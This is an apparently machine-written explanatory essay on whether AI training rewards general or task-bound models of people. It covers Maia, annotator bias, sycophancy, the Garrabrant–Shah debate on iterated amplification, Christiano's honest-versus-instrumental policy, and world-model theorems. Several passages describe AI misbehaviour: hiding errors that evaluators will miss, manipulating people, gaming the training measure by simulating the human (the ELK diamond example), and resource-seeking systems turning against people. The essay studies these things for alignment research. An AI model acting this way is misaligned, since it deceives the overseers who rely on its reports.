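# When AI training rewards a general model of people, and when only a task-bound one

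## What it means to model people narrowly or in general

Many AI systems have to predict things about people, such as what they will do next, what they believe, or which answer they will accept. Whatever inside a system makes these predictions possible is called a human model. Some human models work only for a single task, while others work across situations because they draw on facts about how people think, feel and decide. AI safety researchers care which kind a system acquires, and they disagree about which features of training determine this.

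The chess program Maia is a simple example of a narrow model of people. Most chess engines look for the move most likely to win, whereas Maia predicts the move a human player will make, blunders included. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine versions of Maia, each trained on Lichess games from one band of player ratings. Each version predicted best for players near its own band. Weakening the ordinary engine Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it could search did not have this effect, and its stronger versions still predicted human moves better than its weaker ones at almost every level of player. People often find the good move, so an engine can predict some of their moves just by playing chess well. Maia also predicts how players of a given strength go wrong, but it has no information about how the same players would behave in a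 card game.

A classifier can learn about people without anyone intending it. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three collections of language questions written by crowdworkers. They trained BERT, a language model of the time, with and without a tag identifying each item's author. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the tag raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. The tag contains no science, so the gain had to come from regularities in how each worker wrote questions and answers. On questions by workers absent from the training data, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size.

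A chat assistant has to guess at much more. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, prompted language models to state what they assumed about the person writing to them. In one message, someone wondered whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave three readings of this person. One, with a weight of 0.3, was that the writer suspected they were in the wrong and wanted reassurance. The models produced such readings for personal advice, quarrels between friends, trivia and questions about cancer.

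### A scale with two dimensions

Task-bound human modelling means predicting people only as far as one task requires, with predictions that fail outside that task. General human modelling means predicting people across many situations from shared facts about how they think, feel and decide. These are the ends of a scale, and most systems will fall between them. A system's place on the scale depends on how many kinds of situation its predictions cover and how far they rest on common causes, such as a belief or a want, instead of a separate rule for each situation.

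The second dimension is harder to see from outside. In a standard test from developmental psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box while she is not looking. The child is asked where Sally will look for it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that a child can answer correctly either by understanding that Sally has a false belief or by having only the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from these. The paper calls it causal when it treats mental states as causes of behaviour, and associative when it only maps cues onto behaviour. The difference matters when the question changes. Understanding Sally's false belief also helps the child predict what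 she will tell a friend who asks for the marble and whether the empty basket will surprise her, but the rule about looking does not.

A system with enough separate rules could cover many situations without modeling the common causes of people's behavior. A system could also, in principle, model such causes in only one setting, for example by tracking what players believe in one card game and nowhere else.

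Researchers who study animal minds have debated the same distinction. Chimpanzees stealing food prefer an opaque tunnel to a transparent one and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. They may have learned two separate rules, or they may grasp that a competitor could notice them. To tell which, the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed giving the same animals both tasks close together. If the same thought about being noticed drives both choices, an animal that picks the opaque tunnel should be more likely to pick the quiet door, even after accounting for the effects of the tunnels and doors themselves. If the animals learned two separate rules, there should be no such link. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, doubts that this test would settle the question. An animal could group silence and opacity under a non-mental notion such as detection, which applies to litmus paper as well as to minds,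 and the link would still appear.

The objection is serious for chimpanzees, where the dispute is over whether they have any concept of a mind, but less serious for AI systems, at least when the question is what training rewards. A single internal variable that connects silence with opacity will carry predictions from one case to the other whether or not it should be called a belief. "Shared causes" can therefore be read fairly weakly here, to mean that many predictions depend on one variable.

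Modelling more people, or one person better, does not move a system along this scale. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a way to adapt Maia-2, a later Maia that covers all ratings in one network, to individual players from limited data. The adapted program models one person's chess more closely, but it still models only their chess. The word "general" can be confusing here. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) uses "general theory of mind" for what a network has learned about the common behaviour of all the agents in its training set, as opposed to what it learns about one agent by observing it. A model of people could be general in that sense and still be entirely task-bound.

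### Where people enter the training signal

A training signal is the data, labels, ratings or rewards that developers use to adjust a system during training. People are involved at different points depending on the kind of signal.

In self-play, a system plays against copies of itself and the rules of the game determine the reward. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go this way. People design the game but don't play in it, so earning the reward doesn't require knowing how humans err. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested Leela, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Leela matched human moves more often than the depth-limited versions of Stockfish did, but at roughly the same rate for weak and strong players, which suggests that it was not tracking the habits of players at any particular level.

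When people label training data, they supply the correct answers and sometimes, as in the data that Geva and colleagues used, the questions too. Developers want the system to learn a subject, but it learns from what particular workers wrote about that subject. The workers' habits seem to matter more when there are fewer workers. One worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. In MNLI, 380 workers wrote about 400,000 sentence pairs, and the most productive worker wrote under a tenth of them. Adding some examples from a worker new to the MNLI training data made little difference to accuracy on that worker's other examples.

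In preference feedback, people rate or compare a system's outputs. Developers usually fit a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, then train the system to score well with it. The training process therefore includes a model of human approval by design. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate it, such as approving what looks good in the time available. Preference feedback rewards outputs that do well under these procedures. When an output can look better than it is, a system gains from predicting what the evaluator (the person or program whose judgement supplies the training signal) will fail to notice.

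The last signal is the prediction of human text. In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict large amounts of writing, nearly all of it written by people. To predict how a quarrel or a cross-examination continues, it helps to work out what the speakers believe and want, and the situations vary as much as writing does. The text also reflects the habits of the conversations it records. Cheng and colleagues found that people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person who hears the same question, and they suggest that models trained on conversation between humans fail to adjust for this. Training on further text can shift a model's assumptions again. *Social Priors* (2026) compares a model with versions of it trained on descriptions of AI users. In one example, the antisocial version described a user as treating a task "as a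 tool for emotional leverage", while the original described someone seeking balance or fairness.

Maia's training signal resembles pretraining more than self-play, since Maia and pretrained language models both learn to predict what a human did next. Maia learns only from chess positions and moves, while pretraining covers anything people write. A score on one task can hide that difference. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several programs on predicting human moves in Lichess blitz games. The paper's specialist model, Maia-3, predicted 57.1% of the moves, and the older Maia-2 predicted 52.0%. GPT-3.5, a text model several years old, predicted 53.7%, with the help of earlier moves that Maia-2 does not see. These percentages don't show which program also has a basis for predicting what people do in other situations, such as a quarrel.

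Developers often combine training signals. They typically pretrain a chat assistant and then train it on preference feedback, which makes it hard to tell which stage produced a given piece of knowledge about people. Researchers disagree about whether the source of the feedback or the task matters more.

### Rewarded, acquired, used

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the training signal rewards a general model of people, whether the system has learned one, and whether it uses that model.

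Whether a training signal rewards a human model depends on the incentive, meaning the extra reward or accuracy that a system would gain in training from a better human model once it has mastered the subject matter. Geva and colleagues measured something close to this for a very narrow kind of human model, using author tags that raised accuracy on MNLI from 82.9% to 84.5%. But when they trained BERT to recognise the most productive authors from the text alone, it did poorly, with F1 scores below 0.5 out of 1. A system can therefore have an incentive to model people but learn little about them, because the text gives it too little information.

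A model can also acquire knowledge that it does not always use. The clearest example involves knowledge of chess rather than of people, but the same logic applies. Maia-2 takes a player's rating as an input and predicts what someone of that strength would do. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) selected positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect 172 chess concepts such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating, even though the predicted moves changed enormously. In the lowest band, below 1200, Maia-2 chose the best move in 14.4% of the positions. Retraining only the final layer, which turns internal activity into a move, raised that to 82.8%. Most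 of the gain remained when the researchers trained the layer only on activity from the highest rating, so it did not depend on training with low-rating activity. Someone who saw only the low-rated moves would have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

Behaviour can mislead in the opposite way too. Cheng and colleagues do have evidence that assistants use their assumptions about users. They found directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to the stated assumptions, and could reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear, by pushing the activity along them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a similar behaviour, deference to a user's false factual claims, is mostly not an attempt to please the user. Models also revise their answers in response to claims from outside sources, and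 they defer to the user even when no approval is at stake. If that is right, a model can appear to be catering to somebody's wishes when it is only giving too much weight to whatever the conversation contains.

The distinction between task-bound and general modelling matters for safety because predicting people and manipulating them draw on much the same knowledge. For example, anyone who can predict which errors a reviewer will miss can use that knowledge to hide errors. Kumar and Garrabrant, who argue for more work on AI without human models, put modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space". A training signal that broadly rewards predicting people therefore gives a system means of manipulating them, even if it never rewards manipulation itself. By contrast, Maia's knowledge of beginners' blunders is useful for very little beyond winning chess games. But lacking a general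 human model would not make a system harmless. Moore and colleagues had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that newer ones have since overtaken, try to persuade a bot that responded only to relevant information. o3 excelled when it could see the bot's knowledge and values, but did no better than chance when it had to discover them through conversation, while human persuaders did moderately well. Against human targets, o3 still outperformed the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see what the target knew and valued. A system can apparently persuade people with rhetoric and well-chosen facts, without much insight into the particular person.

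## The argument over what creates the incentive

The dispute over whether the task or the source of the feedback matters more took shape in February 2021, in the comments on *2019 Review*, which reported the results of a vote on posts from 2019 on the discussion site LessWrong. A colleague of Scott Garrabrant's was sad that *Thoughts on Human Models*, which Garrabrant wrote with Ramana Kumar, ranked so low. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that he accepted the post's worry about manipulation but few of its other arguments. He and Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the post in the thread and then in a conversation on 28 February. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript that August as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*.

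Garrabrant and Shah were asking slightly different questions. Garrabrant wanted to avoid human models mainly because overseers need to be able to tell what a system is doing. He thought that with twenty years of hard work, people might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that thinks about humans helpfully from one that thinks about manipulating them. So he cared whether a system models people at all, and at one point called the word "incentive" distracting. Shah mostly talked about what training encourages. The two questions are related because an incentive is one of the main ways a system could come to have a human model.

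### The test case

Both men argued about iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge alone. A person breaks a question into smaller ones, has copies of the AI answer them, and combines the answers. The AI then learns to predict the answer that this team produces. A better AI makes the team better, so the AI has better answers to learn from in the next round of training.

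To save the person's time, the scheme also trains a second model to imitate the person by predicting which smaller question they will ask next and which final answer they will give. Amplification therefore includes a model of a human. In the experiments, however, a hard-coded algorithm took the person's place, so the second model learned to imitate the algorithm instead. The tasks were five small puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and tens of thousands of examples were enough for the model to learn the algorithm's steps. For realistic tasks, Christiano and colleagues expected that imitating the person might require something like a high-quality language model.

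### The task or the source of the feedback

In the *2019 Review* thread, Shah asked Garrabrant whether the AIs in these experiments had any incentive to manipulate the hard-coded algorithm. If not, Shah asked, would anything change if a person replaced the algorithm and gave identical feedback? Garrabrant said nothing would change, leaving aside a system that works out it is dealing with a human and turns against them. He added that these puzzles have so little to do with how people work that they give no incentive even to predict people in general. Shah agreed.

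Training adjusts a system according to the feedback it receives, so two evaluators that respond identically to every output will produce the same system. A human evaluator can therefore create an incentive to model humans only if their feedback differs from what an algorithm would give. Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about how much the two are likely to differ.

Amplification trains a system to predict a person's answers, and Garrabrant argued that this at least provides an incentive to predict the person on a wide range of inputs. If every question is about distances in a network, a rule for distances is enough. If the questions also cover tax policy, medical ethics and a quarrel with a landlord, learning a separate rule for each becomes inefficient, and the system starts to benefit from learning how the person thinks. Amplification tends to widen the range of questions because, as Christiano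 and colleagues note, the training questions must include both the ones people care about and every smaller question that comes up in answering them.

Garrabrant was more cautious about whether amplification rewards manipulation itself. Training aims for the AI's answers to match the team's. The AI could close a gap by predicting the team better or, in principle, by manipulating the person with answers that lead them to say something easier to predict. Amplification adjusts the AI only to improve its predictions, though he suspected that many rounds of training could bring back a weaker pressure to steer the person. Even without that pressure, he said, the scheme gives the AI an incentive to learn *how* to manipulate, because predicting a person across many inputs and manipulating them are such similar tasks.

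Garrabrant allowed one exception, for cases where people imitate a process that isn't human at all, as when someone does long division by the rules. If they answer every question this way, and modeling people doesn't help to model the process, then training gives a system that predicts their answers no incentive to model people. He thought a lot would have to go right for this to work. Someone doing long division gets tired, makes characteristic mistakes and chooses among equally valid layouts. In the later discussion, audience member Donald Hobson made a similar point, that even people who are only solving equations leak information about themselves through side channels. Garrabrant accepted this in theory but hoped a system could do a lot of useful work before the side channels mattered.

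Shah replied that the incentive comes in degrees, with the automated puzzles at one end of a spectrum and sales and marketing at the other. He wrote that a system's position depends mainly on the task and on how developers structure the reasoning. An AI trained to make better transistors will mostly learn about transistors, or possibly about how people think about transistors, even with a person in the loop. In the conversation, he put the amount of human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10 and said that it depends primarily on what developers want the system to do, and less on the source of the feedback. Since amplification is a way of producing feedback, developers could use it to train a very capable physics system that knows little about humans.

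He preferred a spectrum partly because he thought no system could meet the standard in Garrabrant's exception. In his view, thinking about people is always of some use, if only because a system can learn something from the fact that people decided to build it.

Shah's aside about "how people think about transistors" gives an example of a task-bound human model. A system that has learned this can predict an engineer's next design choice, but not how she votes or whom she trusts. Garrabrant can therefore be right that imitation rewards predicting people, while Shah is right that the predictions stay narrow when the technical task is narrow. Marketing rewards broader knowledge of people, whatever the source of the feedback. If a program counts sales and no human ever rates the advertisements, the system still earns more reward when it knows what people notice, believe and want. This example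 probably supports Shah's view best, because the incentive remains without a human evaluator.

### Feedback on the steps

Garrabrant objected that amplification has people do more than supply knowledge of physics. He imagined that humans might have a core method for solving differential equations that is not specific to humans but that they cannot write down as code. If amplification drew only on this method, a system could learn from people without learning about them. But he said in Bensinger's transcript that people also have to oversee the system, whatever the task, and that this oversight captures "the richness of being human" even if the task itself does not.

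Shah restated this in terms of outcome feedback and process feedback. Outcome feedback is based only on the result and can be largely independent of people, as when measuring how fast a transistor switches. Process feedback is also based on the steps, such as whether an approach was sensible or a shortcut acceptable. If there is no correct, human-independent way to judge steps, these judgements will contain a lot of information about the people who make them, and the system will learn it. Garrabrant said that this was stronger than his own claim and that he endorsed it, at least temporarily.

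Shah then estimated that process feedback might multiply the information about humans by ten for a physics task, a number he said he had made up. For sales or marketing, it might add about 1%, because the task already contains so much information about humans. Near the end of the conversation, he acknowledged that he had not appreciated the point about process feedback at the start and had first made a stronger claim.

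The concession is limited. On Shah's figures, physics with process feedback would provide more information about people than marketing only if marketing started with less than about ten times as much as physics, and he had placed technical work and marketing near opposite ends of the scale. So the task can still be the main determinant overall. But process feedback makes the most difference for the tasks that Garrabrant hoped would let developers do without human models. A developer who picks physics for that reason and then has people comment on every step loses some of the benefit.

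Shah pointed out that developers could drop the process feedback by telling people to write down only results, or by replacing those people with an automatic reward where one exists. He also agreed that this would somewhat defeat the purpose of amplification and of debate, a related proposal in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge. Process feedback is there so that humans can oversee the reasoning. Garrabrant described the alternative as something like running an evolution, in which the system finds its own way to reason and people may have trouble understanding it. He came to think that the risks of the two approaches were too different to compare directly.

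A system can hold more information about people without having a more general model of them, and the tenfold figure does not show whether the model is more general. From comments on its derivations, a system might learn that physicists distrust an unexplained approximation, which would help it please physicists but be of little other use. It might also learn that reviewers skim the middle of a long argument and relax when the tone is confident, which would help it with lawyers and programmers too. Process feedback seems likely to reward this more general knowledge mainly when a derivation can look better than it is. Neither man proposed a way to separate the two kinds of knowledge. Their measure, mutual information, concerns how much a system's internals reveal about people, regardless of what the knowledge is useful for.

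### Replacing the people with aliens

In the discussion with the audience, Garrabrant said that amplification, as he understood it, should work as well or almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced all the humans in it. He said twice that he might be wrong.

For a physics task, such as finding out why a chip overheats, the aliens would have to break the problem into parts and put the answers together, and nothing in that work depends on being human. The people who use the finished system would still choose the problem, and Garrabrant thought most of the human values come in through them. Hobson objected that the aliens would not understand English, which amplification learns from the people inside it. He also thought those people supply values too obvious for anyone to state, such as that an AI told to put two strawberries on a plate should do it without destroying the world. Garrabrant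 granted that the people inside the scheme might supply the basics of human values, but no more than that.

A social task, such as getting a divided town to agree on where to build a school, is harder for the aliens, who don't know how humans behave. Garrabrant proposed splitting the work. The aliens would break up all the problems, and humans would only answer the aliens' factual questions about social life. Information about people would then reach the system separately from the method of reasoning. Hobson pointed out that this would require humans, who do both jobs in the actual scheme, to act as though they knew nothing about human society beyond what was on a sheet of paper handed to them. Garrabrant admitted that the social case was more complicated.

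The thought experiment shows whether a scheme needs information about humans from its evaluators, but not whether the training signal contains such information. The physics task passes because alien evaluators would serve equally well. Yet if the real evaluators are people who judge each step, the system still gains by learning what these particular people approve of. A stricter test would be whether replacing the humans with aliens changes the feedback. Aliens reading an instrument would report the same switching speed for a transistor as humans would, but they would probably disagree with humans about which derivations are clear. This test fits the point Garrabrant and Shah had settled in the thread, that only differences in the feedback can matter.

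Even the stricter version misses part of the incentive on social tasks, because swapping the evaluators can reveal only what the evaluators themselves add. Aliens can count the votes for the new school as accurately as anyone, so the swap leaves the outcome feedback unchanged. The system still needs to model the townspeople, because they are the subject matter of the task.

### Reasons that do not come from training

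Shah also gave a reason to doubt that a technical task would keep a system ignorant of people for long. He mostly accepted the case for training systems somewhat more capable than humans on science and engineering alone, because a system that knows nothing about humans is unlikely to deceive them successfully. He was much more worried about using this approach for far more capable systems. A system with goals may seek more resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, including the people in it. It could learn about them quickly and then act against them. Garrabrant agreed that no one should rely on such systems forever.

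This argument works only if the system has goals beyond its task. Shah called that reasonable to worry about but was not quite willing to assume it. The argument also gives a different kind of reason from the others, because the system would have a use for knowledge of people even if the training signal never rewarded it.

Someone in the audience asked about a case in between, a system that reasons about agents in general. Such a system might attack the agents running its environment without knowing they are human. Garrabrant found this scary, though less so than reasoning about humans, and was unsure whether a very powerful system could avoid it. Shah said anyone trying to exclude dangerous reasoning would probably have to exclude this too. A model of agents in general covers beliefs, wants and plans, which is much of what makes a model of humans general. It would lack facts specific to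 humans, such as what people overlook when they are tired.

### When a human model already exists

Another audience question was how anyone could build a system that does not model humans, when developers ordinarily train neural networks on something like all the videos on YouTube. Garrabrant pointed to programs that learn Go without human games. For a system that does start from human data, however, it is not enough to ask what a training signal would teach a system that knew nothing about people.

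Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of iterated amplification, considered such a system in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). Developers train an AI to do some task, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice just wired $1,000 to an account. They train its answers only on questions that humans can answer reliably, and hope it will learn to tell them what it knows. If it bought a stock because it expects a merger, it should say so when asked. Christiano calls this the intended policy. But the AI could instead learn to predict what a human would answer or, more broadly, to game whatever measure the training uses, which he calls the instrumental policy.

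The two policies can give the same answers throughout training and differ only on questions that humans could not have answered on their own. *ELK prize results*, which reports on a later contest about the same problem, calls them the "direct translator" and the "human simulator". In its example, the AI predicts the same observations in two situations, but a diamond has gone from its pedestal in one of them. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator answers yes in both situations, as a person who saw only the observations would. The direct translator answers yes only in the situation where the diamond is still on the pedestal.

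Christiano's reuse argument explains why training might produce the instrumental policy. An AI that trades stocks already has to predict executives and investors. It can answer questions as a human would by applying the same machinery to the person who writes the training answers. Answering honestly may require new machinery to translate the AI's own concepts into ordinary language. In an example Christiano gives with invented figures, the AI's model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify, honest translation takes another 10,000, and predicting the human's answers takes another 1,000. A learning process that favours simple solutions would then tend towards predicting the human. That prediction takes so few extra bits only because the trillion-bit model already includes human psychology, which could not fit into 1,000 bits.

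A training signal can therefore be far too narrow to build a general model of people and still favour using one. An untrained network would learn almost nothing about people from a few hundred ratings of chip designs, but those ratings might be enough for a pretrained language model to connect what it already knows about readers with what these raters like. We can use Shah's spectrum to predict roughly what a system will learn from a task, but it is much less useful for predicting how the system will use what it already knows.

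Reward does not always explain reuse. If every training answer is correct, both policies score equally well, and which one the AI learns depends on which is easier to learn. The instrumental policy scores higher when the answers contain predictable errors, because it reproduces the errors and the honest policy does not. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that it has another advantage, since a correct answer can be worded in many ways and an AI that has to match a human's wording needs a fairly good understanding of how the human thinks. Christiano replied that his proposed remedy avoids imitation and corrects the AI only when one answer is unambiguously worse than another. This would remove the reward for guessing at wording without changing the task, so the form of the feedback can matter even when no one comments on the steps.

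It is unclear how likely the instrumental policy is. Many of the optimistic machine learning researchers Christiano had spoken to expected to find some strategy that makes capable models report their beliefs honestly, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical. Christiano thought his own attempted remedy had failed. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of joint work with him, identifies numerous problems with it and ways to patch some of them. Keeping information about humans out of the AI would undercut the reuse argument, but he doubted developers could do this in practice. He still believed that avoiding the instrumental policy requires something like iterated amplification. Garrabrant worried about what the humans in that scheme would teach a system about themselves, but Christiano saw the scheme as part of the defence, presumably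 because humans with AI help make fewer mistakes for a system to copy.

### Four candidate criteria

Four features in these arguments might decide whether training favours a general model of people: the content of the task, the range of inputs, feedback on the process, and an existing model to reuse. Suppose a laboratory trains a network from scratch to design transistors and scores its designs with a simulator. None of the four features would do much to favour modelling people. The laboratory could then change one feature at a time.

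If the network writes advertisements instead, and is scored automatically by sales, the content of the task has changed, and Shah would expect this to make the largest difference. If the network still works on transistors but engineers judge each step of its reasoning, the change is the addition of process feedback, and both men would expect the network to learn more about the engineers. Garrabrant would also expect a larger effect if the network had to predict the engineers' answers on budgets, safety and staffing as well as on circuits. The range of inputs is the hardest of the four to test alone, because new questions usually bring new subject matter, and some of it will be about people.

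The laboratory could also keep the same task, questions and simulator but start from a pretrained language model. The simulator's scores depend only on the designs, so the model's knowledge of people would be of little use. Once engineers rate the designs, even if they judge only results, Christiano's argument predicts that the pretrained model may use that knowledge, where the blank network would learn a few narrow rules about what these engineers like.

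## What formal results say about when a human model must be learned

Changing one feature of a training set-up at a time, as with the transistor laboratory, suggests when the incentive to model people grows, but not by how much. Information theory has a unit of measurement, the bit, which is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The mutual information between two quantities, measured in bits, is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a rater approves exactly the answers that have a diagram, and those are half of all answers, then knowing whether an answer has a diagram gives one bit of information about the verdict. It gives no information if diagrams make no difference to the rater.

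In the 2021 discussion with Garrabrant and Shah, Donald Hobson objected that mutual information between a system and humans was too weak a test of whether the system models them. A system that understands only physics shares some information with people, who know physics too and whose bodies obey it. Hobson proposed something closer to mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts. Garrabrant said he had not meant plain mutual information as the actual test, and suspected that the right concept, perhaps a "logical mutual information", did not exist yet.

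Hobson's condition also suits training signals. Write T for a training target such as a label or a rating, S for the subject matter, and P for facts about the people who supplied the target. The conditional mutual information is

I(P; T | S) = H(T | S) − H(T | S, P)

where H(T | S) is the uncertainty about the target that remains for someone who knows the subject, and H(T | S, P) is what remains for someone who knows the people as well. Pretraining penalises a language model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next word. Under this kind of penalty, the formula gives exactly the most that knowledge of P can take off the average penalty, so it measures the incentive in bits per example.

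The link is weaker when training rewards only correct guesses. Suppose an inspector marks borderline parts as faulty 60% of the time when she is alert and 80% when she is tired, and she is tired half the time. Knowing her state gives about 0.035 bits of information about her verdict on each part. But "faulty" is the best guess in both states, so a system scored on accuracy gains nothing from knowing her state.

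### Bridges and essays

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive to learn a model of people can vary. Workers grade bridge damage in 100 photographs on a scale of 1 to 10. Ninety of the grades follow from the damage. Six differ from what the damage alone would suggest because of a fixed convention, such as an instruction to give any visible rust at least a 4. Three differ because of the workers' personal traits, such as one man's reluctance to give very high grades, and one is a slip of the hand. A system that knows everything about bridges and nothing else can get 90 grades right.

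Other people rate 100 persuasive essays on the same scale. The quality of the argument determines only 40 of these ratings, a convention about length determines 10, what the raters believe and care about determines 45, and noise accounts for the other 5.

| What the system knows | Most bridge grades it can get right | Most essay ratings it can get right |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | 90 | 40 |
| The subject and the convention | 96 | 50 |
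| The subject, the convention and the people's traits | 99 | 95 |

Knowing the people's traits adds 3 points on the bridges and 45 on the essays, which illustrates Shah's spectrum from technical work to marketing. But a system that has already learned the subject and the convention still gets four bridge grades in a hundred wrong, and three of those errors come from the workers. Even on a technical task, then, most of its remaining improvement would come from modelling people. Whether it can learn anything from three grades in a hundred depends on how much data it has and how regular the workers are.

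### Why more information need not mean a broader model

The rust convention affects twice as many grades as the workers' traits do, yet a system can learn it as a single rule. A personal bias can be just as simple. Suppose two reviewers compare pairs of answers, and each pair goes to one of them at random. One reviewer always prefers the longer answer and the other always prefers the shorter. Someone who knows everything about the answers but not who reviewed them can only guess which was preferred, so knowing the reviewer adds a full bit of information per comparison, the most that a choice between two options can carry. A system can use this information by looking up the reviewer and comparing the two lengths, without any model of the reviewer's psychology.

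A theorem about optimal behaviour, from *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and colleagues, 2026), supports the same point. The researchers consider an environment with n states and m possible actions in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and mⁿ policies pick one fixed action per state. The researchers assume that every possible environment is equally likely, then calculate how much one learns about the environment from finding out which policy earns the most reward. By symmetry, each of these policies is best in an equal share of environments, so identifying the best one narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, or n log m bits.

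With 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits, in an environment that takes 1,900 numbers to describe. The figure is the same for every non-constant reward function. Rewards for pleasing a supervisor and for stacking crates would both give 46 bits, so we cannot tell from the total whether a policy contains information about supervisors or about crates. Harwood and colleagues also make no claim about the form the information takes inside a system.

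### When competence requires a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask whether a system that can achieve many different goals must have learned how its environment works. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can reach any state from any other. They define a world model as an approximation of these transition probabilities.

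A goal in this setting is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between several such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either complete a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

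Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider can then work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a stiff door opens on 35% of pulls. The outsider gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways, and the agent's first move commits it to one of them. If it moves left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in 20 pulls. If it moves right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. When k is 6, moving right is better, with a 58% chance of success. When k is 7, moving left is better, with a 60% chance. An optimal agent therefore switches from right to left when k reaches 7, which gives an estimate of 7 out of 20, or 35%. By repeating this for every state and action, the outsider recovers the whole model without looking inside the agent.

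For a true probability p, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the limit is about 0.25 for goals of depth 10, 0.075 for depth 100 and 0.024 for depth 1,000. For an agent with only half the best possible success rate, the limit at depth 100 is still 0.10. So even mediocre performance on long goals requires a fairly accurate model. The guarantee is weak for rare events. At depth 100, with δ at 0.1, the limit for something that happens 1% of the time is about 1.5 percentage points, so the agent could act as if it never happened.

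The result is different for agents with only immediate goals, which they must achieve right after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal behaviour by these agents doesn't let us infer useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Such an agent might have a world model, but its success is not evidence that it does. This matters for preference feedback when people rate single answers. To choose well, a system has to know which answer a rater is most likely to approve, but not how likely approval is or what the rater would do next.

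The main theorem applies to agents that never randomise and always see the true state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both conditions. For agents that randomise, the proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two alternatives with equal probability would reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser for these agents, but the estimate still becomes exact as the goals get longer.

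Cifuentes's result for agents that do not see the true state holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof refer to the hidden states, and the agent can achieve them by moving almost at random, provided it makes the right commitment at the start. It may reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred instead to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

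These results all concern systems that are already competent. Richens and colleagues also note that their proof shows a policy encodes a world model, but doesn't show that the agent uses that model, for example to plan.

### People as part of the environment

Applying these theorems to people is an inference that goes beyond what Richens and colleagues proved. If a customer's reply counts as a state and a sales message as an action, then the transition probabilities include the chance that the customer buys after each message. A system that came close to the best possible performance on long and varied goals involving customers would need good estimates of these chances. But some of their assumptions fit people badly. People change with experience, so the probabilities do not stay fixed, and someone who has learned a secret cannot return to not knowing it.

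The inference is weakest for what people believe and want, because a system or its trainers can observe ratings, purchases and replies, but not the beliefs and wants behind them. Training on such signals is closer to the case in which, according to Cifuentes, an agent need not know the underlying world. A system trained this way will need a model of people's beliefs only if it cannot predict their observable reactions well enough without one.

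The scope of the goals also matters. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of tasks, and those tasks determine which distinctions it must make. Nayebi observes that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish things its goals never test.

The closest formal counterpart to a task-bound human model comes from robotics. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) that an agent able to achieve a set of intended results must have a partial world model that predicts the outcomes relevant to those results. A robot that can pick up blocks has to predict what happens when its gripper closes beside a block, but not what happens everywhere else in the room. A partial model may cover only some situations, or only some aspects of each. A partial model of people could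 likewise cover only customers in a shop, or cover everyone but predict only whether they approve.

A model that covers many situations could still be just a long table of probabilities. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. In their 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues compare this theorem with their newer result and conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. For example, when two variables change together, an agent that stays in one environment can plan perfectly from the transition probabilities without knowing which variable influences the other.

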